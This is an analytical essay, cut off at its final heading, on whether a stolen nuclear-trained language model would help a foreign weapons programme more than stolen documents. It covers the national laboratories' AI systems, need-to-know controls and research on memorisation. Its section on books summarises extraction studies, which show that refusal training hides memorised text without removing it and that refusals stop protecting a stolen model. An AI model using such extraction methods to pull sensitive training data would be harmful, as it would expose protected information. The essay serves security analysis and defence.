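# The proliferation value of a stolen nuclear-trained AI model compared with stolen documents

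## What is being compared and how its value is measured

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, oversees them. Since 2025 the laboratories have run commercial language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on classified computers, and NNSA has asked companies how they would train such models on its data. A model trained on nuclear weapons records would hold some of their content in a form that a thief could copy and query. Whether that copy would help a foreign weapon programme more than the records themselves depends partly on how language models work, but more on how much written knowledge of any kind helps people build a bomb.

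### Language models in the weapons complex

OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model was installed on Venado, a supercomputer that researchers from all three laboratories share. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there on a classified network and would help study subjects including the ageing of plutonium. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised at how fast people came to depend on it.

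In September 2026, Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that a frontier commercial model running on the laboratories' air-gapped computers (machines with no link to outside networks) had helped to design a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The work is part of a wider programme, the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The programme is to draw on the government's classified datasets.

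Those datasets are also moving to the cloud. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with Amazon Web Services, that its sites may use for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the US legal category for classified information on the design, production and materials of nuclear weapons. The cloud will connect scattered laboratories and plants and host NNSA's first Genesis work. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026), Williams said NNSA relies on industry because companies now outspend the government on AI by so much that the government "can no longer set the pace".

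Running a model near classified records is different from training one on them, and there is less evidence about training. A week after the Genesis order, NNSA invited outside ideas on AI for classified work in a request for information, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025). The agency asked about tools for fine-tuning and training models in classified settings, and about joining general-purpose models to specialised ones that use NNSA's data. The request doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it shows what the agency is interested in.

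The Pentagon has its own plan, separate from NNSA's, to train AI models on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that defence officials were discussing secure data centres where AI companies would train military versions of their models (excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*). The examples were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are general military data rather than warhead designs. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models could until then process classified material but not be trained on it, and the Pentagon planned to test the training first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon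 already had commercial frontier models on its classified systems, and that about 90% of the classified work that once ran on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers.

None of these announcements confirms that a language model has been trained on Restricted Data. Keating writes that the results of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now "training data" for AI, but that is a reporter's phrase and could equally describe a chatbot or a program that predicts how materials behave. The closest candidates are Terrier and Chandler, AI systems built on the weapons laboratories' own records, though how well they fit depends on which records were used.

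There is no public report of a theft either, at least where one might expect to find one. Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions breaches of OpenAI's internal systems and FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI firms, but it reports no stolen nuclear-trained model. A government that lost or stole such a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

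### What is in the file

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, usually billions of them, and training sets their values. The model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough rounds, the weights hold everything the model can do. They don't store the training text as text, but its effect on them may let the model reproduce some passages word for word, though not most of them.

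Fine-tuning continues this process on an existing model, using a chosen body of text. If that text consists of nuclear weapons records, the result is a nuclear-trained model.

Retrieval does not change a model's weights. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Without the document store, the model has no more information about those documents than it had before. According to public accounts, o3 on Venado is a commercial model with access to classified data. A thief who took only its weights would therefore get roughly the model OpenAI supplied, which would be a serious loss for OpenAI but would not reveal weapon secrets.

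The relevant theft is of model weights changed by training on the records. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware can run the model without its owner. The owner can't switch the copy off, correct its mistakes or see what anyone asks it.

Size gives a thief no reason to prefer a model to documents stored as digital text. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists the starting models for a joint training project at the three laboratories, including Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. At the common two bytes per weight, the largest of these takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A typed page of plain text takes up around 3,000 bytes, so the same space would hold about 45 million pages. Drawings, scans and simulation output are far bulkier than plain text, and paper is bulkier still.

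The real difference is in how the two are kept. An archive sits in many places under many rules. At Los Alamos, Keating saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. Training pulls material out of such stores and leaves its traces in one file. (Retrieval also pulls the documents together, it should be said, and so does a shared cloud. Part of the new risk to the archive comes from making it convenient for AI to use.)

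Unlike a stolen model's answers, a stolen document also has a date, an author and a place in a series, and an expert can check one page against another. Some of the model's answers will be hallucinations, which are fluent and plausible but false. A false answer may set a weapon programme back more than no answer, because somebody may base further work on it.

### Knowledge, and what it can't replace

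Weapon knowledge can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as drawings, measurements, test reports, computer codes and procedures. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people acquire by practice and find hard or impossible to write down, such as a machinist's feel for a cut that is going wrong or a designer's sense of whether an odd result deserves investigation or comes from a faulty instrument. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term, held that people know more than they can tell. People pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working next to each other. Keating notes a related problem at Los Alamos, where junior scientists used to learn their craft through routine work that AI now does faster.

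A language model trained on records learns only explicit knowledge, the kind that is written down. There is still a serious argument that it could supply a little of what an experienced colleague supplies. The records of a long programme contain failures, corrections and second thoughts scattered over decades. A model might combine these into one answer (synthesis) or use them to suggest why a piece of work has gone wrong (troubleshooting). Documents alone do not provide either. If a nuclear-trained model is worth much more than its documents, these two abilities are probably why. The objection is that the most valuable judgment was never written down, so training on more records would not recover it.

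Whether it has a stolen model or stolen documents, a weapon programme still needs fissile material, engineering and testing, which neither can supply. Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the explosion takes place. Engineering requires factories, machine tools and people who can turn a drawing into parts that fit and work. Testing, whether of components or a whole device, shows if the parts behave as designed.

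Fissile material is usually the heaviest of these burdens. According to Vox, most of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, took place at the industrial plants that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and produced plutonium at Hanford. Comparatively little of it was theoretical work at Los Alamos. Because Restricted Data covers the production of materials as well as the design of weapons, knowledge can lighten this burden somewhat, but it can't remove it.

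The American laboratories have the documents, the test results and the people who understand both, yet *ASC Federated Models*, Sandia National Laboratories' description of the joint training project, puts the cycle for modernising the deterrent at over a decade. The comparison with a first crude bomb is imperfect, because a modern thermonuclear warhead has to meet requirements that a crude bomb does not, and part of the decade goes on production queues and reviews. Still, such a long cycle in the country with the most records suggests that having every record does not make weapons quick to build.

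### Proliferation value and the four holdings

The proliferation value of a stolen item is the time, cost and failures it spares a weapon programme, compared with what the programme could have had otherwise. For time alone one can write

$$V = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}},$$

where $T_{\text{without}}$ is how long the programme would take using the best substitute open to it, and $T_{\text{with}}$ is how long it would take with the stolen item. The same subtraction works for money and for failed attempts. $V$ can be negative, if the item misleads.

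A document's secrecy does not determine its value to a nuclear programme. A closely guarded report is worth little to a programme whose own staff could work out its contents in a month.

The other is that time saved in one place may not shorten the whole. Suppose a programme produces its fissile material and does its weaponisation (the design, engineering and assembly that turn the material into a working weapon) side by side. Then the total time is roughly the longer of the two:

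$$T = \max(T_{\text{material}}, T_{\text{weaponisation}}).$$

If a state needs six years to produce fissile material and four years for weaponisation, and does both at once, a stolen model that halves the weaponisation time doesn't get it a weapon any sooner, though it may save money and prevent some failures. A state that already has the material would get its weapon two years sooner. The model's value therefore depends heavily on whether the thief already has the material.

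The thief might end up with any of four holdings:

1. Documents alone, which people read and search by hand.
2. Documents plus an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run, which searches the documents by retrieval.
3. The stolen nuclear-trained model alone.
4. The stolen model and the documents together.

A stolen model should be compared with stolen documents plus an open-weight model, because a competent thief of documents would have both. In 2026, anyone who steals a digital archive can download a capable open-weight model for free and use it to search and question the files on an offline computer. The Pentagon used models with classified material in a similar way until the training plan. Most alarm about a stolen model rests on an implicit comparison with documents alone, which fits a thief in 1950 or 1990 who had only the paper.

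The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. In an invented example, a programme needs eight years with stolen documents alone, six and a half with the documents and an open-weight model to search them, seven with the stolen model alone, and six with the stolen model and the documents together. Compared with the documents alone, the stolen model saves a year. Compared with the documents and an open-weight model, the stolen model alone takes half a year longer, and it saves half a year only if the thief also has the documents.

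The laboratories' joint project allows an unusually clean comparison because it starts from open-weight models, which a thief could download for free. Stealing the trained model would add only the changes that training on the records made to the weights. The question is then whether the records are more useful trained into the weights or kept as documents that the model can read. A stolen commercial frontier model would complicate the comparison, because the thief would also gain any general ability the company had not released to the public. That ability is valuable, but it is not nuclear knowledge, and counting it as such would inflate the estimate.

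The documents also have an advantage over the model, because their holder can use them to fine-tune an open-weight model, while someone with only the stolen model can't recover the whole archive from it. The holder's own model would probably be worse than the stolen one, since preparing records for training is skilled work. Much of the laboratories' archived data is raw or unstructured, according to CSIS, and NNSA's request had a whole heading on how to curate it. A thief who takes the finished model benefits from that work without having to do it. Messy records also hamper retrieval, which is the best reason to doubt that an open-weight model with access to stolen files would perform as well in practice as in theory.

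This comparison assumes the theft has already happened, but the four holdings are not equally easy to obtain. Carlson says one reason to train a joint model is that the laboratories can't easily share their datasets, which limits retrieval, but may be able to share a model. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a related worry about the Pentagon's plan, reported in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*. He warned that if a whole department uses one model, staff may get information from it that they lack the clearance to see. Likewise, a thief with access to a shared model but none of the archives behind it could steal only the model, and would not have the option of taking documents to use with an open-weight model.

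## AI built on the weapons laboratories' own records

Los Alamos runs an AI system called Terrier that searches classified weapons documents and answers questions from them. Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore have also trained a prototype language model, Chandler, on data that each laboratory keeps at its own site. Of the two, only Chandler could be a nuclear-trained model, because Terrier retrieves documents without changing its language model's weights.

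### Terrier

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *WRS Capabilities Booklet* says the laboratory manages the nation's largest repository of classified weapons data. The archive holds tens of millions of documents, according to Bartman's *Mapping knowledge for machines* (2025), including some from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores for American weapons. In Bartman's *Fetching for knowledge* (2026), Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, says her team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of records. The figure is believable, since for an archive of 20 million documents it works out at about 40 documents every working day.

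Terrier's engineers began with a map of weapons concepts and the relations between them, which they call an ontology or knowledge graph. They drew it from long interviews with weapons experts, work that Bartman says took the better part of a decade. The map helps because physicists, engineers and manufacturers at the laboratory may use different words for the same thing, and a plain word search would miss documents that use another group's terms. Software then turns scanned pages into text. Language models now summarise each document, pick out keywords and draft its catalogue entry, which weapons experts can review.

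When someone asks Terrier a question, the software finds relevant documents and the chatbot answers with results from them. Ham (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, adds that the chatbot links to the documents behind each answer. By January 2026 it covered more than two million documents, perhaps a tenth of the archive at most.

Terrier limits what each user can see under need-to-know rules, which require a person to have both a security clearance and a work-related need for the particular information. Ham calls security and the enforcement of need-to-know Terrier's "number one mission". When the software takes in a document, it links the document to groups of people who may see it. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already required need-to-know enforcement for Titan on the Red, a machine-learning search project that preceded the chatbot.

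### Chandler and joint training

The three laboratories developed Chandler to address a different problem, which is that they have data they can't easily share. They used federated learning, which *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as joint training without bringing the raw data together. Sandia Lab News announced the prototype in December 2025 in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

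The laboratories start with identical copies of one model. Each trains its copy on its own records, and because the records differ, the copies drift apart. The laboratories then exchange the changed weights, without the records, and software averages them into a single model. Every laboratory replaces its copy with the average and trains again. For any one weight, the standard form of the calculation is

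$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + n_3 w_3}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3},$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the values that came back from the three laboratories and $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the amounts of text each one trained on. Suppose the amounts are equal and a weight that started at 0.50 comes back as 0.53, 0.47 and 0.56. The next round starts from 0.52. The software does the same for billions of weights, and it does so repeatedly because copies that have drifted a long way apart don't average well.

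Carlson's slides describe the joint project without using the name Chandler. They report tests on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public scientific papers. Training a model with 8 billion weights took 45 hours with all the papers in one place, and 28 hours when the laboratories trained it jointly over eight rounds, each handling a third of the papers. The joint run of the 70-billion-weight model was still unfinished. The slides show that the method runs at this scale, but not how well the jointly trained models answer questions, because they give no scores for that.

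The project also has "actual data from three labs", according to Carlson. Sandia's first contribution was about 150 million tokens, or roughly 200,000 typed pages. Neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News states whether any of this material was classified, and the indirect evidence is inconclusive. A Livermore official said in a Newswise announcement that RZAdams, one of the machines used in the tests on public papers, is part of Livermore's unclassified computing, but the laboratories may have used other machines for their own data. Sandia wants the project to produce models tailored to nuclear deterrence work at all three sites.

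Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the project, told Sandia Lab News that NNSA will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" with its classified datasets. Hammond called federated training a critical tool for this work. The laboratories have therefore built the means to produce a nuclear-trained model, and Hammond expects to use it. It is not known whether Chandler is already such a model.

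### What a thief would hold

Someone who stole all of Terrier would have the documents, the index and a chat model. The chat model would be the least valuable part, since Ham notes that the team can easily swap one for another. The index is worth more than it sounds because its concept map records how experienced weapons people connect ideas, which is some of the knowledge they would otherwise carry in their heads. The map would save a newcomer much confusion over vocabulary, though it wouldn't turn them into a designer. The access rules would offer no protection after the theft, because Terrier's software enforces them and a thief can read the copied files without it. The labels might even help the thief by pointing to the documents that the laboratory guards most closely.

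A thief who got only the index would still have summaries and keywords for many classified documents, and would learn what exists and what to look for next.

A thief who stole Chandler would have the weights but no documents to check its answers against. The weights would also leave out a good part of any weapons archive, because the project's models handle only text for now and anything that exists only as a drawing or plot would be missing. Carlson lists equations and figures among the difficulties even with public papers. Terrier's developers are also still looking for better software to read images, but a thief who has the drawings can look at them directly.

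Terrier's two million documents also contain at least ten times as many pages as Sandia's first contribution to the joint project. A thief who stole the prototype described in public accounts would probably learn less than they hoped. A later model trained on much more material would be more worrying.

### The argument from synthesis

Need-to-know rules limit who reads each file and also keep most people from seeing how files in different compartments fit together. In a hypothetical case, a purchasing memo records a change of supplier, a workshop log from some months later records a run of rejected parts, and a test report mentions an odd reading that its author blamed on the instrument. Different groups hold these records, and hardly anyone is allowed to read all three. Anyone who did would start to suspect the supplier. A model trained on all three might link the problems to the supplier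 for whoever asked, including a thief who had never heard of the memo.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now builds AI for intelligence agencies, shares Aalok Mehta's worry about clearances. If every analyst's assistant had all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window", he says in German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). Raymond's company prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the technical point is correct. A retrieval system can check a user's permissions before the model receives a document, whereas a model's weights can't be separated by clearance because training on any record may change any of them.

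That creates a difficulty for NNSA even if no one steals the model. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order approved in August, allows weapon data only on networks that limit access to people with a need to know the specific information. A single model trained on all the records could probably comply only if every user had a need to know everything in them. The laboratories might train separate models for separate compartments, or leave out the most sensitive records. Either choice would make the resulting models less useful for synthesis and less worth stealing.

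US rules already allow a collection to be treated as more sensitive than anything in it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) provides for classification by compilation, which applies to large numbers of often similar pieces of information. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified pieces, or raise the level of one whose pieces are already classified, if the selection, arrangement or completeness of the pieces adds enough value. A related rule covers a few facts that make a classified statement only when combined in a specific way. Officials never mark a compilation portion by portion, as they would an ordinary classified report, and nobody could mark a model's weights that way either.

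Under the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011), a set of documents that together gave a complete weapon design carried a special mark, Sigma 18. If the documents were separated, they lost the mark, though each kept its own classification. The 2026 order abolished the category, but its description of Sigma 18 as information that could spare a foreign programme nuclear testing or most of its research comes close to defining proliferation value.

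All this is good evidence that officials thought assembled records would help a foreign programme more than scattered ones. It is much weaker evidence that a model would help more than documents, because a stolen archive is also a compilation. The model has an advantage when the thief couldn't have assembled the archive, as is the case with joint training. The three laboratories' records are never held in one place, and only the shared weights draw on all of them, so a single theft of the model might yield something from all three sites, while a thief of documents would have to steal from each. The weights also travel between the laboratories in every training round, which puts more copies in more places.

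The argument also assumes that training connects separate records. Next-word prediction doesn't specifically reward linking the supplier in the memo to the rejected parts in the log, and a model might learn both without ever producing the link. Retrieval makes the connection easier to draw by giving the model both records at once, provided the search finds both. A trained model has a better chance than retrieval when nobody would have thought to search for the memo.

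### Building a search tool from stolen documents

A thief who has the documents doesn't need Chandler to search across compartments, because an open-weight model could read the whole stolen copy without access groups restricting it. The method is publicly known, and German describes several companies that sell the parts of such systems, in which the language model does the processing and the sensitive files are stored in a searchable library.

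Los Alamos's experience suggests that a thief would have an easier job in some ways. Bartman says Terrier was hard to build partly because of the classified network's constraints and the need to check each user's clearance and need-to-know. A foreign programme could ignore the American access rules and build on any computers it liked. It would still have to buy hardware, which Ham says "cannot be faked".

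The concept map would be harder to reproduce, because a thief would have no Los Alamos veterans to interview. Language models can extract much of the vocabulary from the documents themselves, and Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, told Bartman that this is much faster than interviewing experts and mapping what they know from scratch. But weapons experts at Los Alamos can review the result, while a foreign team would have to trust it or learn from its mistakes. Old scans would add errors, since earlier versions of Terrier's text-recognition software often misread documents and so filed them badly. The thief's tool would be rougher than Terrier unless the thief had also stolen Terrier's index.

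Training a model on the stolen documents would also take little computing. Carlson's 45-hour run used four common commercial graphics processors. At the same rate, training on Sandia's 150 million tokens would take under four hours. For a model of this size, preparing the records would take far more work than training.

The reply to the argument from synthesis is therefore strong if the thief has a large digital archive. It is weaker if the archive is on paper or poorly scanned, and it fails if the thief could get only the model.

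### What may still favour the trained model

The model is somewhat more portable than the documents. If Terrier's two million documents averaged ten scanned pages each, at 100 kilobytes a page, they would take up two terabytes, about fourteen times as much as the joint project's 70-billion-weight model. Transferring them would be slower and more conspicuous, but a two-terabyte drive still fits in a pocket.

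A model trained on the records may also interpret them better than one that only retrieves them. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the joint project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's work because they lack access to the specialised data. Retrieval supplies the missing facts, but a model that wasn't trained on the laboratories' jargon may search for the wrong thing or misinterpret the results. This advantage is greatest when the thief also has the documents, because someone with only the weights has no records to give the model.

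Correction by experts would be the hardest advantage to copy. Suppose cleared weapons scientists graded a model's answers during training, and the training adjusted the weights towards the answers they preferred. Their grades would reflect judgments that appear in no report, such as whether an explanation is plausible or misses the likely cause. A thief who trained an open-weight model on the stolen documents would not get those judgments. If anything could make a nuclear-trained model worth clearly more than its documents, it is probably a large amount of this expert grading.

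There is no public sign that cleared experts' grades have been used to train a model. Carlson reports that training on graded answers improved the models, at much higher cost, but another language model did the grading. The only cleared experts publicly described as reviewing an AI system's output check Terrier's catalogue entries, and their corrections go into an index beside the documents. Grades must also exist as data before they can change a model's weights, so a thief might find the file of grades and train another model on it.

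### Understanding without memorising

The Chandler team intends to keep improving the model while making sure that it will "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it", according to Sandia Lab News. This rule makes sense for sharing between laboratories, because Livermore could get useful answers that draw on Sandia's records without being able to print out the records. A model that repeats whole pages would defeat the purpose of keeping the data at its own laboratory, and researchers can measure how much of its training text a model repeats.

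The researchers would meet their goal if Chandler or its successor could correctly explain a classified finding without reproducing a sentence of the original report, but the weights would still reveal Restricted Data to a thief. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that contains them, so a reworded secret is still a secret. A foreign engineer could use the paraphrase, and might well prefer it to a long report full of unfamiliar jargon.

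The two halves of the aim also conflict. Engineers often need an exact value, and a model can supply one from its weights only if it memorised that value in training. If the researchers suppress memorisation, the model will tend to give a figure that is nearly right or invented. American staff can look up the correct figure, but a thief without the documents can't. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the general problem to German. "Feed it enough, it knows too much", she said, but with too little it can't do its job.

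Success would therefore remove only some of what a thief might want. Exact figures and verbatim procedures would become unreliable. Broad principles would survive, but many of those are in open textbooks, so they would add little. The valuable remainder is the experience that falls between the two, such as which approaches a laboratory tried and dropped, and why. If somebody wrote the reasons down, a model can convey them in its own words without memorising a page, and a programme that heeded them could avoid repeating some of the failures.

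## How much of its training text a model keeps

Outsiders can't test a model trained on weapons records, but researchers have tested ordinary models on novels, medical records and lists of facts. The results give a fair idea of what a thief might find in stolen weights. Many of the results concern memorisation, which here means reproducing a passage of the training text word for word, or nearly so.

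### Books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models and 200 books. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that developers had used to train several of the models. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by writers who were suing Meta, the company behind the Llama models. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to produce each short stretch of a book word for word, and counted a stretch as memorised only if the probability was far higher than chance could explain. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

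Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, about 49% of *The Alchemist* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. The share memorised can therefore differ by a factor of more than 200 between two novels in the same training set. The model had memorised about 0.6% of passages picked at random from the whole of Books3.

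Repetition explains much of the gap. Each time a sentence appears in training, the program adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to produce it. A bestseller's text appears often because fans quote it and websites copy it, while an obscure novel may appear only once. The effect is also visible within a single book. The largest models, from four different companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that people quote widely online. Small models also generally memorise less than large ones.

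Models do not memorise every famous book, though. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that Llama 2 models had memorised *The Great Gatsby* well and Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* barely at all, although both are classics of the 1920s. It also found more memorised text when it counted passages with a few small errors. Low scores can likewise understate how much a model has memorised. When Cooper and colleagues ran a more thorough version of their test on Llama 3.1 70B, the share of *Beloved* they found memorised rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

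The text that recurs most in a weapons archive is probably classification notices, standard forms and the results that later reports keep citing. A model trained on the archive would probably keep more of that text than of a lone report on one failed part.

Commercial models give similar results, with even wider variation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

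Refusals of that kind would offer little protection once a model was stolen. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got commercial models to reproduce up to 85–90% of some books and concluded that training a model to refuse hides memorised text without removing it. Any filters that a company runs outside the model would not apply to a stolen copy.

The failed extractions in the study by Ahmed and colleagues may matter more to a thief than the successful ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of *A Game of Thrones* by the study's measure. It instead produced a fluent scene with the right characters in the right wood, in sentences that aren't in the novel, with no indication that the text was not the original. Anyone with the book can see the difference at once, but a thief who has the weights and no documents has nothing to compare the output with.

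### Specialist records

A nuclear-trained model would start as a general model and receive the specialist text later, so evidence from medical models is a closer match in this respect than evidence from novels. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied several Llama models that developers had trained further on medical text, and counted how often a model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

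For clinical guidelines, the rate was about 10% with a 7-billion-weight model called Meditron and 22% with its 70-billion-weight version. It was about 1% with the Llama model that the smaller Meditron was built from. For full journal articles, both versions of Meditron stayed below 0.5%, barely above the starting model. The researchers read 400 of the longer matches from the guidelines and found that 192 were the same disclaimer, which said that the website was for education and not for treating patients. The headline rate therefore overstates how much medicine the model had memorised, although it had also kept useful material, such as instructions for taking drugs.

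Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 hospital records from Yale. Across 10,000 answers, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information. Most were dates and ages, but 901 were names. Training can therefore make a model retain rare details, such as a patient's name, as well as text from bestselling books.

Trainers usually run through a small collection several times, so the model sees each passage repeatedly. With a related model, the rate of memorised passages rose from 7.5% after the seventh pass to 11.6% after the tenth, while the model got worse at diagnosing new patients. NNSA's trainers would face the same trade-off and would have good reason to stop early. Later training on other tasks wouldn't rid the model of memorised passages. Of all the passages Meditron reproduced before or after such training in one test, it reproduced 87% both times.

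### How much would fit

Any set of weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. The researchers trained small models, with at most 20 million weights, on strings of random symbols. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The researchers kept enlarging the data until the amount stored stopped growing, and took that plateau as the capacity. Doubling the precision of each weight doubled the file size but raised the capacity by less than a tenth.

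With eight bits to a byte, a model with $N$ weights could hold at most

$$C = \frac{3.6 \times N}{8} \text{ bytes}.$$

Suppose an archive has two million documents, about as many as Terrier covers, and each runs to 10,000 tokens. That makes 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes of plain text at four bytes a token. A model with 70 billion weights could hold about 31.5 gigabytes, so it seems that well over half the archive would not fit.

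These figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the 3.6 bits measure information after compression, while the 80 gigabytes are raw text. English is redundant enough that ordinary compression software shrinks it to about a third of its size. That would bring this archive to about 27 gigabytes, which would just fit if the model held nothing else.

But the model does hold other things. Meta trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, 750 times as many as in the imagined archive, before releasing it for others to train further. A model that already holds grammar, chemistry, computer code and most of *Harry Potter* has to share its capacity among all of them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace these with general patterns. Once the data set was large enough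 and had no duplicates, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages they had not been trained on.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is also only one estimate, from very small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits across earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits when small models had to memorise random labels. A model with 70 billion weights could hold 17.5 gigabytes at two bits per weight, or about seven at 0.8 bits. Filling that capacity also takes repeated training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

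The limit would therefore matter if the laboratories trained a medium-sized model on a whole archive, but not if they used a small collection. The 150 million tokens that Sandia first gave to the joint project behind Chandler come to about 0.6 gigabytes of raw text, about 2% of what a 70-billion-weight model could hold. The limit also wouldn't matter much for a commercial model with a trillion weights, which could hold up to 450 gigabytes by the same formula. In those cases, the harder problem is getting new facts into the weights reliably and getting them out again.

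### New facts and false answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted simple factual questions by whether a Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly with the number of new facts learned. After training on unfamiliar facts alone, it answered 37.5% of a general set of test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 25.8% if training continued until it had learned all the new facts.

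A nuclear-trained model would have to learn mostly unfamiliar facts, so the result seems to count heavily against its value. Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is much less inevitable than it first appeared.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies to control exactly which facts a model had been trained on. When every example of one type of fact, such as what each person had studied, was new, accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious harm if there were no familiar examples of the same type alongside them. This is a problem for weapons work because, although a commercial model has been trained on plenty of public physics, some kinds of classified record have no public counterpart. Dang and colleagues also found that adding a few familiar facts near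 the end of training partly fixed the problem.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reported a stronger remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the original effect, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known. They then penalised the model during training for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop to about two points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

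The researchers think this happens because new facts interfere with similar old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model started making mistakes about Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. The main experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so the remedy may work less well on large ones. Still, skilled trainers now seem able to reduce hallucination after fine-tuning.

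Kaplan and colleagues were mostly concerned with protecting what a model already knew. A thief would care more about whether it had learned the new material, and the results on that are modest. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that plain further training on a small set of documents is ineffective. Its remedy is to have software rewrite the documents into a much larger synthetic collection and train on that, which is another way of repeating the material. *SPA* (2026) uses the same approach so that a model can answer questions about a specialist collection without access to it. *KItCAT* (2026) compared a new training method with training on many rewordings of each document. Each reached only about 27% accuracy on a test of facts about companies, though combining them did better.

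Some of the missing facts may still be in the weights. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites work by Calderon and colleagues, who found that models fail on facts mainly because they can't recall them, and less because they never stored them. A stolen model might therefore contain more facts than its answers suggest, but it might also fail to produce one when someone needs it.

### Facts that no single document states

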